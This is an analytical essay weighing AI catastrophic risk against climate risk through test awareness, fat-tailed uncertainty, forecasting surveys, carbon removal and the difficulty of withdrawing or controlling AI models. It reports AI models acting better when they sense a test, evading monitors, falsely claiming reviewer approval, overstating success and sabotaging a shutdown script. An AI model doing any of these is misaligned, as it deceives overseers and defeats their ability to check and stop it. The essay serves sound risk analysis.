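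Two experiments suggest that models can behave better when they think someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing had little effect, reducing its rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to say that it was in a test, it misbehaved more often in some scenarios.

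Evaluators have begun to discount good results. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, explaining that the model often recognized the scenarios as tests, so the results might not represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before release and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

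Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognize the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, which would appear only in situations it does not recognize as tests, and in 1% of those. If the model passes 300 tests without recognizing any, the chance that it has the flaw falls to 0.5%. If it passes all 300 but recognizes 270 of them, the chance falls only to 7.6%. If it recognizes all of them, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the developer adds.

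### How far the evidence goes

Much of this evidence comes from situations researchers constructed, often to tempt a model into misbehaving. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, but mostly in tests where it was told to. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

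Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but it did substantially better when told what the test was for and worse when given a false purpose. The models seem to have failed partly because they misidentified what the tests were measuring. That is good news about those models, but their test scores were still a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

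Studies of real use avoid the problem of artificial settings. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% of sessions included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% included severe cases of overstating success. For example, some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. These agents were cutting corners on ordinary jobs. The study shows that some models work around oversight even without a test designed to provoke it, but it doesn't show that any of them had long-term plans.

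Some sceptics object more broadly to the premise that AI is different from every earlier technology. People who expect catastrophe often reject comparisons with electricity or the internet, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system could get around whatever limited the damage before. Sceptics reply that no observation could refute this, because if today's systems are harmless, people who expect catastrophe can still say that later ones will not be. Models' ability to tell when they are being tested seems to make the problem worse, since a bad result shows that a model is dangerous, while a good one might show only that it can hide the danger.

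The claim that models recognize tests can be refuted, so it escapes the sceptics' valid objection that an argument is worthless if it counts every result as bad news. Li and colleagues' models could have scored 0.5, and peralice's experiment on Fable 5.1 found almost no effect. A clean result would be evidence of safety if the model could not tell the test from ordinary work. Nobody can yet test the further claim that a future system will be able to defeat every safeguard at once. The history of other technologies can't settle it, because none of them could look for weaknesses in the safeguards around it, so it is hard to justify confidence either way.

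Climate policy has strategic opponents too, such as fossil fuel companies and the governments that blocked the plan at COP30. Volkswagen even sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them, as American regulators found in 2015. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, much as Zhang did with coding agents.

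Volkswagen cheated on laboratory emissions tests, but this did not change how the gases behaved in the air. Catching such a company, or outvoting opponents of climate policy, also leaves the physical problem as it was. If an AI system works against its safeguards, however, it may respond when they are improved, which could change the problem.

### What this does to the insurance premium

Each additional year of flood records improves the estimate of flood risk. Terrorism insurers had much less information. After September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism because they could not price it, and Congress passed a law requiring the government to share the largest losses. Brown and Cox worry that this protection gives owners less reason to make their buildings and power grids harder to attack. A government promise to cover losses from AI could likewise give developers less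 reason to prevent them.

In Weitzman's terms, a thousand tests that a model recognizes as tests may add very little to *n*, the number of independent studies. A short record without disasters doesn't add much either if the systems of the past few years were too weak to defeat their safeguards. The tail of the distribution that contains ruin therefore stays fatter than one would expect from the number of clean results, which strengthens the insurance argument.

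The size of the premium is much harder to defend. Suppose that each of the three safeguards fails 1% of the time, and that ruin follows if all three fail together on one critical occasion. With the other settings of Weitzman's worked example unchanged, a society should give up about 0.1% of its consumption to remove the risk if the safeguards fail independently, 50% if a tenth of their failures have a common cause, and 91% if all of them do. Testing the safeguards one at a time can't narrow this range, because each one's failure rate is the same in all three cases.

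Developers' risk estimates don't establish how much more to spend on safeguards either. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which is a reason to spend more. Research on how safeguards fail together would help more than another round of tests that models can recognize. It could show that the safeguards are independent, which would justify a smaller increase in spending, or reveal a shared weakness while there is still time to fix it.

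## What each field's science can say about the worst outcomes

The insurance argument requires a probability of ruin, or at least a reason to think the chance isn't negligible. Climate scientists have worked on the upper end of their estimates for more than forty years and have recently made real progress. AI risk researchers have mostly collected opinions, and they disagree about whether those opinions are useful evidence.

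### How feedback makes a long tail

Climate sensitivity is the amount by which the planet eventually warms if the CO2 in the air doubles and stays doubled. Without feedbacks, the answer would be about 1.2 °C. But warming also puts more water vapour in the air, melts bright ice and changes the clouds, and together these effects add more warming. Let *f* be the share of any warming that comes back as further warming. The first 1.2 °C then brings another 1.2 × *f*, which brings another 1.2 × *f*², and so on. The series adds up to

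warming = 1.2 °C / (1 − *f*)

A feedback *f* of 0.6 gives 3 °C of warming, 0.7 gives 4 °C and 0.8 gives 6 °C. If scientists think that *f* is 0.7 but could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, warming could be as much as 1 °C lower or 2 °C higher than they estimate.

*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) showed that this simple formula accounts for the long upper tail in most published estimates. The table applies the formula to an average *f* of 0.65, with errors that follow a bell curve.

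| Typical error in *f* (standard deviation) | Chance of 4.5–8 °C | Chance of more than 8 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | under 0.01% |

Halving the error from 0.20 to 0.10 removes most of the chance of extreme warming but leaves the chance of 4.5–8 °C about the same. As the error shrinks, some probability moves into that band from the far tail, and about as much moves out of it towards the middle. Roe and Baker therefore expected better knowledge of clouds or ice to narrow the range very little, and forecast that the next IPCC report would give much the same range as the last. They were right about that report, which in 2013 put sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the range an American panel had proposed in 1979.

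### How independent evidence narrowed the range

Seven years later, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the range by combining what scientists know about individual feedbacks with the record of recent warming and evidence from past climates. The last ice age gave the strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, because with a sensitivity that high the planet would have cooled more than it did. The paper gave a 66% chance that sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3 and 4.7 °C.

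Combining several kinds of evidence helps rule out wrong values, because a wrong value would have to fit all of them. Suppose a climate sensitivity of 3 °C fits each of three kinds of evidence three times as well as 6 °C does. If the errors are independent, the three together favour 3 °C by 27 to 1. If one shared mistake could explain all three results, they favour it by little more than 3 to 1. Sherwood and colleagues judged their lines of evidence largely independent. But because they used climate models to help interpret every line, they also tested how their estimate would change if one line were worthless.

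Leaving out any one set of observations raised the top of the 90% range to 5.1 °C at most. Leaving out the evidence on individual feedbacks raised it to either 5.2 or 6.9 °C, depending on the prior, which is the probabilities that researchers assume before they look at the evidence. Without knowledge of the mechanism, the upper limit depended heavily on those starting assumptions.

The IPCC reached a similar result the next year. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. They had high confidence in each limit except 5 °C, where they had medium confidence because they could not rule out higher values. Recent warming does little to constrain the top of the range because feedbacks may strengthen as the pattern of warming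 changes. The spread among climate models has also grown, from 2.1–4.7 °C in one generation to 1.8–5.6 °C in the next, according to Sherwood and colleagues. Observations continue to support values near the middle of the range, most recently in Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*.

### Weitzman's figures after the narrowing

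Weitzman's 5% chance of more than 10 °C and 1% chance of more than 20 °C describe something broader than the range of 2 to 5 °C, so the figures are not directly comparable. Weitzman took 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007, gave them equal weight, and got a 5% chance that ordinary climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10 °C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming would release, for example from thawing permafrost, which an earlier study had estimated would add 0.067 to the feedback factor *f*. This small addition matters a great deal when *f* is already close to 1. A sensitivity of 7 °C corresponds to an *f* of 0.829, and adding 0.067 raises the sensitivity to 11.5 °C, which Weitzman rounded down to 10.

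The same addition turns Sherwood and colleagues' 4.7 °C into about 6.4 °C. So, on the same basis, the estimate of the warming that has a 5% chance of being exceeded has fallen from 11.5 to 6.4 °C in a little over a decade. Weitzman called his own figures unbelievably crude and said his argument did not depend on them.

Probabilities outside the 90% range still depend partly on the assumed shape of the error curve. If errors in *f* follow a bell curve that matches Sherwood and colleagues' range, the chance that ordinary sensitivity exceeds 10 °C is about one in 2,000. A Student's *t* curve with five degrees of freedom has fatter tails, and with the same 90% range it puts the chance at about one in 200. Sherwood and colleagues used that shape for some of their inputs in one test, and their 90% range widened only slightly, to 2.2–4.9 °C. This is good evidence that the range is sound, but it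 doesn't establish how likely sensitivities above 10 °C are.

Economists know even less about what such warming would cost. In 2012 Weitzman compared a standard damage curve, of the kind Nordhaus used, with a version he had altered to give larger losses at high temperatures. Both curves put the loss from 2 °C of warming at about 1% of world output. At 6 °C, the standard curve gave a loss of 8% and the altered one 50%. At 12 °C, the losses were 26% and 99%. Nobody has observed an economy at those temperatures, so no data favour either curve. Weitzman had argued in 2009 that, for this reason, the possible loss of welfare would remain practically unlimited even if physicists could prove an upper limit on warming.

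In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate. The comparison tested estimates of the most likely warming rather than the worst outcomes, but it shows that the people who estimate those outcomes understand the climate well enough to predict its ordinary behaviour decades ahead.

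### What estimates of AI risk rest on

No one has an equivalent of 1.2/(1 − *f*) for AI. Researchers argue on conceptual grounds that a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to resist correction. In experiments, models exploit mistakes in scoring or recognise that they are being tested. Trends in computing power and task length show how fast capability is growing, but not what a system would do with it. Experts weigh all this informally and give numerical estimates, which researchers then collect. The table gives the most widely cited results.

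| Who answered | What the question covered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (about 1,300) | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (about 660) | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (about 660) | The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% |
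| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The first three rows come from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. They contacted everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied. The wording clearly affected the answers. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Answers also varied widely. The average answer to the first question was 16%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

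The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, in which 169 people argued over their forecasts for months and earned money for good ones. Superforecasters and AI specialists ended almost as far apart as they had begun. The institute then tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks of discussion and reading, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.1% to 0.12% in the other. The estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

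Answers from the public are even less stable. When the institute gave people examples of rare events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from a few percent to less than one in a million. Answers that depend this much on how the question is asked don't reflect a belief about the probability in any useful sense.

AI forecasters have a short track record, and it isn't good. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, but this is weak support for their higher estimate of extinction, because the institute found little relationship between people's accuracy about the near term and their beliefs about the long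 term. All these figures are also three or four years old. Christiano's estimate of even odds takes account of recent systems, but it is one person's judgement.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can get a probability from past frequencies, as insurers do for car accidents, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but neither is available for AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement. This can be valuable for predicting elections or wars because forecasters see the results and learn from them, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

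The usual way of scoring forecasters makes this worse. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster always gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in 10,000, this hundredfold overstatement adds only about 0.0001 to the average penalty. By comparison, answering 50% to every question gives an average penalty of 0.25. A forecaster can therefore qualify as a superforecaster despite being badly wrong about every rare event.

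Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that the risk is zero. They want governments to prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low, and to be very reluctant to restrict AI based on a probability estimate. Their argument is convincing as a criticism of the surveys, but less convincing as a guide to what governments should do, because a decision not to restrict AI also assumes something about the risk, even if the government never names a probability.

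In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. The usual argument is that people will specify the goal imperfectly, a system with a flawed goal gains by taking resources, taking enough of them kills everyone, and a sufficiently powerful system can get around any restriction. The researchers take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test it.

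They explain the method with the example of a rocket. If Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't test his claim, however precise it is. Likewise, a model in which an AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" can't test whether people would specify harm badly. A useful model must represent people and their welfare as made of smaller parts, let the AI take almost anything apart, include an outcome that stands for extinction, and offer some way around the restrictions, such as persuading people or making copies. For a rigorous result, experts must also be able to work out the AI's best strategy and prove that it is the best. Experts can do this for some versions of poker, though those games have hardly any of the other features. The real world has all of those features, but experts can't work out the best strategy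 there and prove that it is the best.

Experiments have the opposite problem, since a decisive one would require building the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to assess the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not it is real. They leave open the option of splitting the question into parts that researchers can study separately. Climate scientists did this without a full solution for the atmosphere, by estimating the feedbacks from water vapour, ice and clouds one by one and adding them up. This worked because the separate feedbacks in *f* are additive. Whether the parts of the AI argument combine so simply is unknown, and the previous section's example of three safeguards with a shared weakness suggests that they may not.

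### Scenarios with prices attached

Insurers sometimes have to price events that have never happened. The US Treasury asks them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The first team then publishes the story with the estimates and writes another, so that over time more of the dangers nobody had imagined are described and priced.

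The expected yearly loss is the sum of frequency times cost over all the scenarios. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack shuts down a regional power grid | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| AI-assisted attack stops a national payment system | 1 in 500 | $200 billion | $0.4 billion |
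| AI helps someone to start a pandemic | 1 in 2,000 | $5 trillion | $2.5 billion |

The total is $3 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues' formula implies that an analyst who never speculates and notices only half of this risk will underestimate it by $1.5 billion. But most of the total comes from the pandemic, the scenario underwriters know least about. If their estimate of its frequency is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true total could be as low as $0.75 billion or as high as $25.5 billion.

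The best idea in the proposal is to have one group write the scenarios and another estimate how likely they are. A vivid scenario makes a danger feel likely, and someone whose job is to estimate its probability has less reason to be carried away. A scenario with causes and dates also shows where somebody could have intervened, which a 5% probability alone does not.

The mathematics supports less than it seems to. It proves that analysts who don't speculate underestimate the risk only relative to the speculators' own estimate, not relative to the true risk, so the proof would hold even if every story were far-fetched. The model also assumes that underwriters' mistakes average out to zero, which no one can check for events that have never occurred. Most importantly, it assumes that the average loss is finite and that the loss distribution has a finite moment-generating function. Weitzman defined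 a fat tail as one for which that function is infinite, so the basic model excludes the case in which his argument applies, although Carpenter and colleagues say that others have extended this kind of mathematics to extreme losses.

They also acknowledge that real disasters cluster, that scenario writers have blind spots, and that a misaligned system might read the published scenarios and choose something that isn't in them. Underwriters' experience comes from damaged buildings and injured workers, and it is hard to see how it would help estimate the risk of human extinction. The method looks useful for AI-assisted attacks on a city or a power grid, but much less useful for permanent loss of control of AI.

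### Two readings of ignorance

Weitzman's dismal theorem supports two nearly opposite views about vague probabilities of disaster. Weitzman argued that the vaguer the probability, the more seriously society should take the disaster, while critics of AI forecasts see a vague probability as a reason to ignore the number.

There is almost no data on ruin from AI, so the thickness of the tail depends almost entirely on *k*, the theorem's term for prior knowledge. By Weitzman's logic, a small *k* is a reason for more insurance. The critics can reply that the analyst chose *k*, so a thick tail reflects that choice and isn't evidence about the world.

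The critics are right that an estimate of AI risk depends heavily on the prior. When Sherwood and colleagues removed one of their three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity, they still had two good ones, yet the choice of prior moved the top of their range by 1.7 °C. AI risk has no settled mechanism and no past cases, so estimates of it must depend on the prior far more. This applies to reassuring estimates too, because a prior that makes ruin a one-in-a-billion event is also a choice that no measurement justifies.

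A more serious difficulty for Weitzman's reading is that ignorance gives other risks fat tails too. A future pandemic might end civilisation unless advanced AI has produced a cure in time. There are no data on that either, so by the same logic it deserves a fat tail, which is a reason to build AI faster. Climate policy hardly has this problem, because there is no comparably plausible way for burning less coal to lead to ruin. A government can't decide whether to speed up or slow down AI on the basis of ignorance alone. It needs some reason to think that one of the two dangers is more likely, or that one policy would do more to reduce the danger it targets.

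Some of the steps towards a catastrophe from AI have already been observed. Training can reward the wrong behaviour, and models do exploit that. Some models evade monitoring in ordinary use. Nobody has shown the last step, in which faults like these lead to a loss of control that people can't reverse. The probability of the worst outcomes therefore has some evidence behind it, but not enough for an estimate like the one Sherwood and colleagues made for climate sensitivity. Anyone who puts the risk at 20% has to explain why the last step is likely, and anyone who puts it at one in a million has to explain why that step is nearly impossible when the earlier ones have already happened.

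### What remains of the insurance argument

The insurance argument depends less on the disputed figures than one might expect. The table shows how much of its consumption a society should give up to remove the whole risk, using Weitzman's worked example with the lower value-of-life parameter of 100.

| Chance of ruin | Whose estimate | Share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worried group after eight weeks | 95% |
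| 3% | AI specialists in the tournament | 75% |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the tournament | 28% |
| 0.12% | Unworried group after eight weeks | 11% |
| One in a million | Illustration only | 0.01% |

No real policy removes the whole risk, but even on the unworried group's figure, a measure that removed a tenth of it would be worth about 1.2% of consumption. The argument therefore holds under the best-known sceptical forecasts, and it fails only if the chance is hundreds of times smaller still. Its real opponents are Narayanan and Kapoor rather than the superforecasters who say 0.38%, because if the figures carry no information, neither 0.38% nor 20% supports the argument. Evidence about mechanisms would answer their objection in a way that another survey would not.

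### What an expert assessment can deliver

The IPCC gives governments a range, the probability that the true value lies within it, and its level of confidence in that probability. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings.

Two efforts now do something similar for AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, has appeared yearly since 2025, with shorter updates in between. Governments nominate advisers but do not approve the text. The report covers what AI systems can do, how well safeguards work, and the disagreement over loss of control, but it does not estimate how likely loss of control is. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and it is supposed to produce an annual report that informs policy without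 prescribing it. Its mandate excludes military uses.

Either body could copy the IPCC's practice of rating its confidence in each finding. "Models can recognise many tests" would get high confidence, and "current safeguards would hold against a much more capable system" would get low confidence. Policymakers could use these ratings even without an estimated probability of extinction. Either body could also publish dated forecasts, such as whether next year's models will evade their monitors more often, and then score them. Over time, the scores would give AI researchers a track record like the one Hausfather and colleagues compiled for climate models. Building it would take less than 40 years because new AI models arrive every few months.

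The two bodies that assess AI can't yet produce the IPCC's most valuable result, an estimate of how likely extreme outcomes are, based on a known mechanism. They are also short of data. Anyone can download a century of temperature records, but AI developers hold much of the best evidence about their own systems, and neither body can require them to share it.

An expert assessment may be useful even if it doesn't estimate how likely the worst outcomes are. Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the political scientist Bentley Allan, who found that climate scientists got governments to act without first turning their uncertainties into calculable risks. They presented warming as a security threat whose consequences were uncertain and might be catastrophic. The dates fit this account. Governments signed the climate convention in 1992 and adopted the Paris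 Agreement in 2015, and in both years the official range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same as in 1979.

So the argument for expert assessment is weak for AI if governments expect a probability of ruin, but much stronger if they would act on an agreed description of the danger. In 1992, scientists already agreed on why CO2 warms the planet and argued mainly about how much, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether the mechanism behind the danger exists. Until that changes, a government that dislikes a panel's conclusions can easily find qualified people who reject them.

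## What can be undone

A government that acts on a mistaken assessment may be able to correct the mistake later. That depends on whether people can remove the cause of the harm, repair the damage, and reverse the original decision without giving up more than they will accept. Some of these may be possible when others are not. Banning leaded petrol, for example, cost drivers little, and the lead from exhaust soon cleared from the air, but people who breathed it as children still live with the effects.

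### Why CO2 and its warming last

Plants and the surface of the ocean quickly take up about half of the CO2 that people emit. Much of the rest has to mix into the deep ocean, which takes centuries, and seawater absorbs less as it becomes more acidic. Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009) estimate in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* that about 20% of the emitted CO2 is still in the air after 1,000 years, the same as Weitzman's figure. Chemical reactions with rock remove this last part over many thousands of years.

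If 50% of CO2 emissions are in the air at the peak and 20% are still there a thousand years later, about 40% of the increase in concentration remains. For example, if CO2 rises from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million to 550 and all emissions then stop, it will still be at about 388 in a thousand years.

The planet hardly cools in that time, because it had not fully warmed when emissions stopped. While CO2 is rising, the cold deep ocean absorbs so much heat that the surface reaches only 50–60% of the warming that level of CO2 would eventually cause. After emissions stop, the ocean absorbs less and less heat, which warms the surface, while the falling CO2 cools it. The two effects roughly cancel because the same slow mixing carries both heat and carbon downwards. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, 550 parts per million would eventually cause 2.9 °C of warming, but the surface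 would have warmed by only 1.5 to 1.8 °C at the peak. The 388 parts per million left after a thousand years would cause 1.4 °C.

The zero-emissions commitment is any further change in temperature after emissions reach zero. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared climate models in 2020 and found values between −0.36 and +0.29 °C after 50 years, with an average close to zero. Planners can't rely on the average, though, because the Grantham Institute's *Overconfidence in overshoot* (2023) gives a one-in-six chance of more than 0.2 °C of further warming after net zero.

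### The price of going back

The United Nations Environment Programme concluded in September 2026 that the world will exceed 1.5 °C of warming within a few years. In its most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at 1.8 °C and falls to 1.6 °C by the end of the century (The Irish Times, *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost*, 2026). To lower the temperature, people would have to remove more CO2 from the air than they emit.

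The IPCC's central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ emitted warms the planet by 0.45 °C. If cooling mirrors warming, cooling the planet by 0.1 °C means removing about 220 billion tonnes. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, put current removal at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by forests, soils and wood products. Even if all emissions had stopped, removing 220 billion tonnes at that rate would take a century. At $200 a tonne, the removal would cost $44 trillion.

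Newer methods remove only about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If that amount kept growing at its recent rate of 40% a year, it would reach a billion tonnes in about 18 years, but companies have recently built only a fifth of the capacity they planned. *Costs and Potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates for each method, three of which appear below.

| Method | Cost per tonne of CO2 | Possible removal per year under stricter assumptions |
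|---|---|---|
| Planting and restoring forests | $5–53 | up to 2.2 billion tonnes |
| Burning plants for energy and storing the CO2 underground | $15–400 | 0.1–0.9 billion tonnes from dedicated plantations |
| Biochar (charcoal made from plant material) | $70–360 | up to 2.7 billion tonnes |

The amounts don't simply add up, because the methods compete for land and plant material.

Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, estimated how much carbon dioxide the world might need to remove. They took an emissions path that would probably keep peak warming close to 1.5 °C and ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model. In the middle half of the results, returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 required removing between 0 and 400 billion tonnes. They recommend building the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes as a hedge, but doubt that anyone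 can count on having it in time.

Some losses would remain even if the temperature came back down. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century above 1.5 °C adds about 40 cm to sea level by 2300, on top of the roughly 80 cm expected without overshoot. In *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways*, Meyer, Bentley and colleagues (2022) modelled more than 30,000 species in a scenario that temporarily exceeds 2 °C. They found that dangerous temperatures would arrive suddenly for many species but recede gradually, and species that die out in the meantime will not return.

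Rainfall changes with temperature, so it could recover if the planet cooled. Without large-scale removal of carbon dioxide, the loss of rain would last for centuries. Solomon and colleagues expected 2 °C of warming to reduce dry-season rain by nearly 20% in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. By comparison, the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s involved a drop in rainfall of about 10% that lasted no more than two decades.

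### What stops a developer from withdrawing a model

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off, but an emitter has no similar way to stop the warming caused by CO2 it has already released. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because the update made the model too flattering. Withdrawing a model doesn't repair damage already done, but it prevents that copy from doing more.

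**Published weights.** Anyone who has a model's weights (its internal numbers) and enough computing power can run it. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online, and Meta sent takedown requests but could not retrieve the copies. People who have the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into a model. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

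The barrier to recalling released model weights is physical, as it is for CO2, because nobody can gather up what has dispersed. But weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and the largest models need expensive chips, so governments could still restrict their use by controlling data centres. That gets harder as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models are about four months behind closed ones, which suggests that a government might have only a few months between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the release of a downloadable model with a similar one.

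**Theft.** The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy them in just over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, the same theft would take almost 12 days, which leaves more time to notice it. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways of attacking a developer's security, including bribing its staff.

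After an AI model is stolen, the barrier to shutting down every copy is mainly strategic, since the thief will hide the stolen copy and may be a government beyond the reach of any court. The developer can still switch off its own copy, but the theft can make it less willing to do so, because that would leave the thief with an ability that nobody else has.

If every company deleted its models, researchers would still know how to train new ones. The remaining barrier would be cost, which is falling. At the rate of improvement in training methods that Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $600,000 in five years, even if chips got no cheaper.

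Knowledge can also fade. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because designers learn much of their skill from one another and it disappears when nobody practises it. Training a frontier model also takes a lot of unwritten skill. But published papers and code would give anyone starting again a big advantage, so a ban would have to last a long time before the loss of skill made starting again much harder.

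The more an economy depends on AI, the harder it is to justify switching the AI off, even if the off switch still works. Suppose a disaster would cost a country 100, and switching off its AI systems would prevent the disaster but cost 2. The government should switch them off if the risk of disaster is above 2%. If the cost of switching off doubles every two years as hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on AI, it will be 16 after six years, and the government should then switch the systems off only if the risk is above 16%.

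AI systems can be hard to withdraw once people and businesses depend on them. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gave some idea of the disruption this could cause in July 2024, when it disabled about 8.5 million computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Dependence on fossil fuels creates the same economic barrier, through power plants, cars and jobs, and governments can overcome it with money and time.

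People could still cut the power to an AI system that had escaped their control, if they knew where it was running. But the system might try to stay running by copying itself elsewhere, concealing what it was doing or persuading people to leave it on.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a mild version of this in 2025. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of problems and warned it that a script would shut down the computer before all of them were finished. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly prioritised the shutdown over the task. The models were apparently trying to finish the task rather than survive. That is reassuring as long as models follow clear instructions, but a much more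 capable system that ignored them would be hard to stop whatever its motive.

### Institutions that could outlast their makers

AI might also make political decisions permanent. Dictatorships usually change because dictators die, their successors want something else, or rivals overthrow them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change.

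Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarizes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and give the system control over the police and the army, which by then might consist largely of machines. It would also store copies of the system in many places. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to asking James Madison what the US Constitution means instead of having judges interpret it.

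Storing the copies is the easy part. If each of ten sites had a 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and the government replaced lost copies every year, it would lose all ten in the same year about once in 10<sup>20</sup> years. This assumes that the sites fail independently, but a war or coup could destroy all ten together. The argument therefore works best for a power with no serious rivals. Two rivals could also use the method to enforce a treaty, which would prevent cheating but might leave them stuck with a bad agreement.

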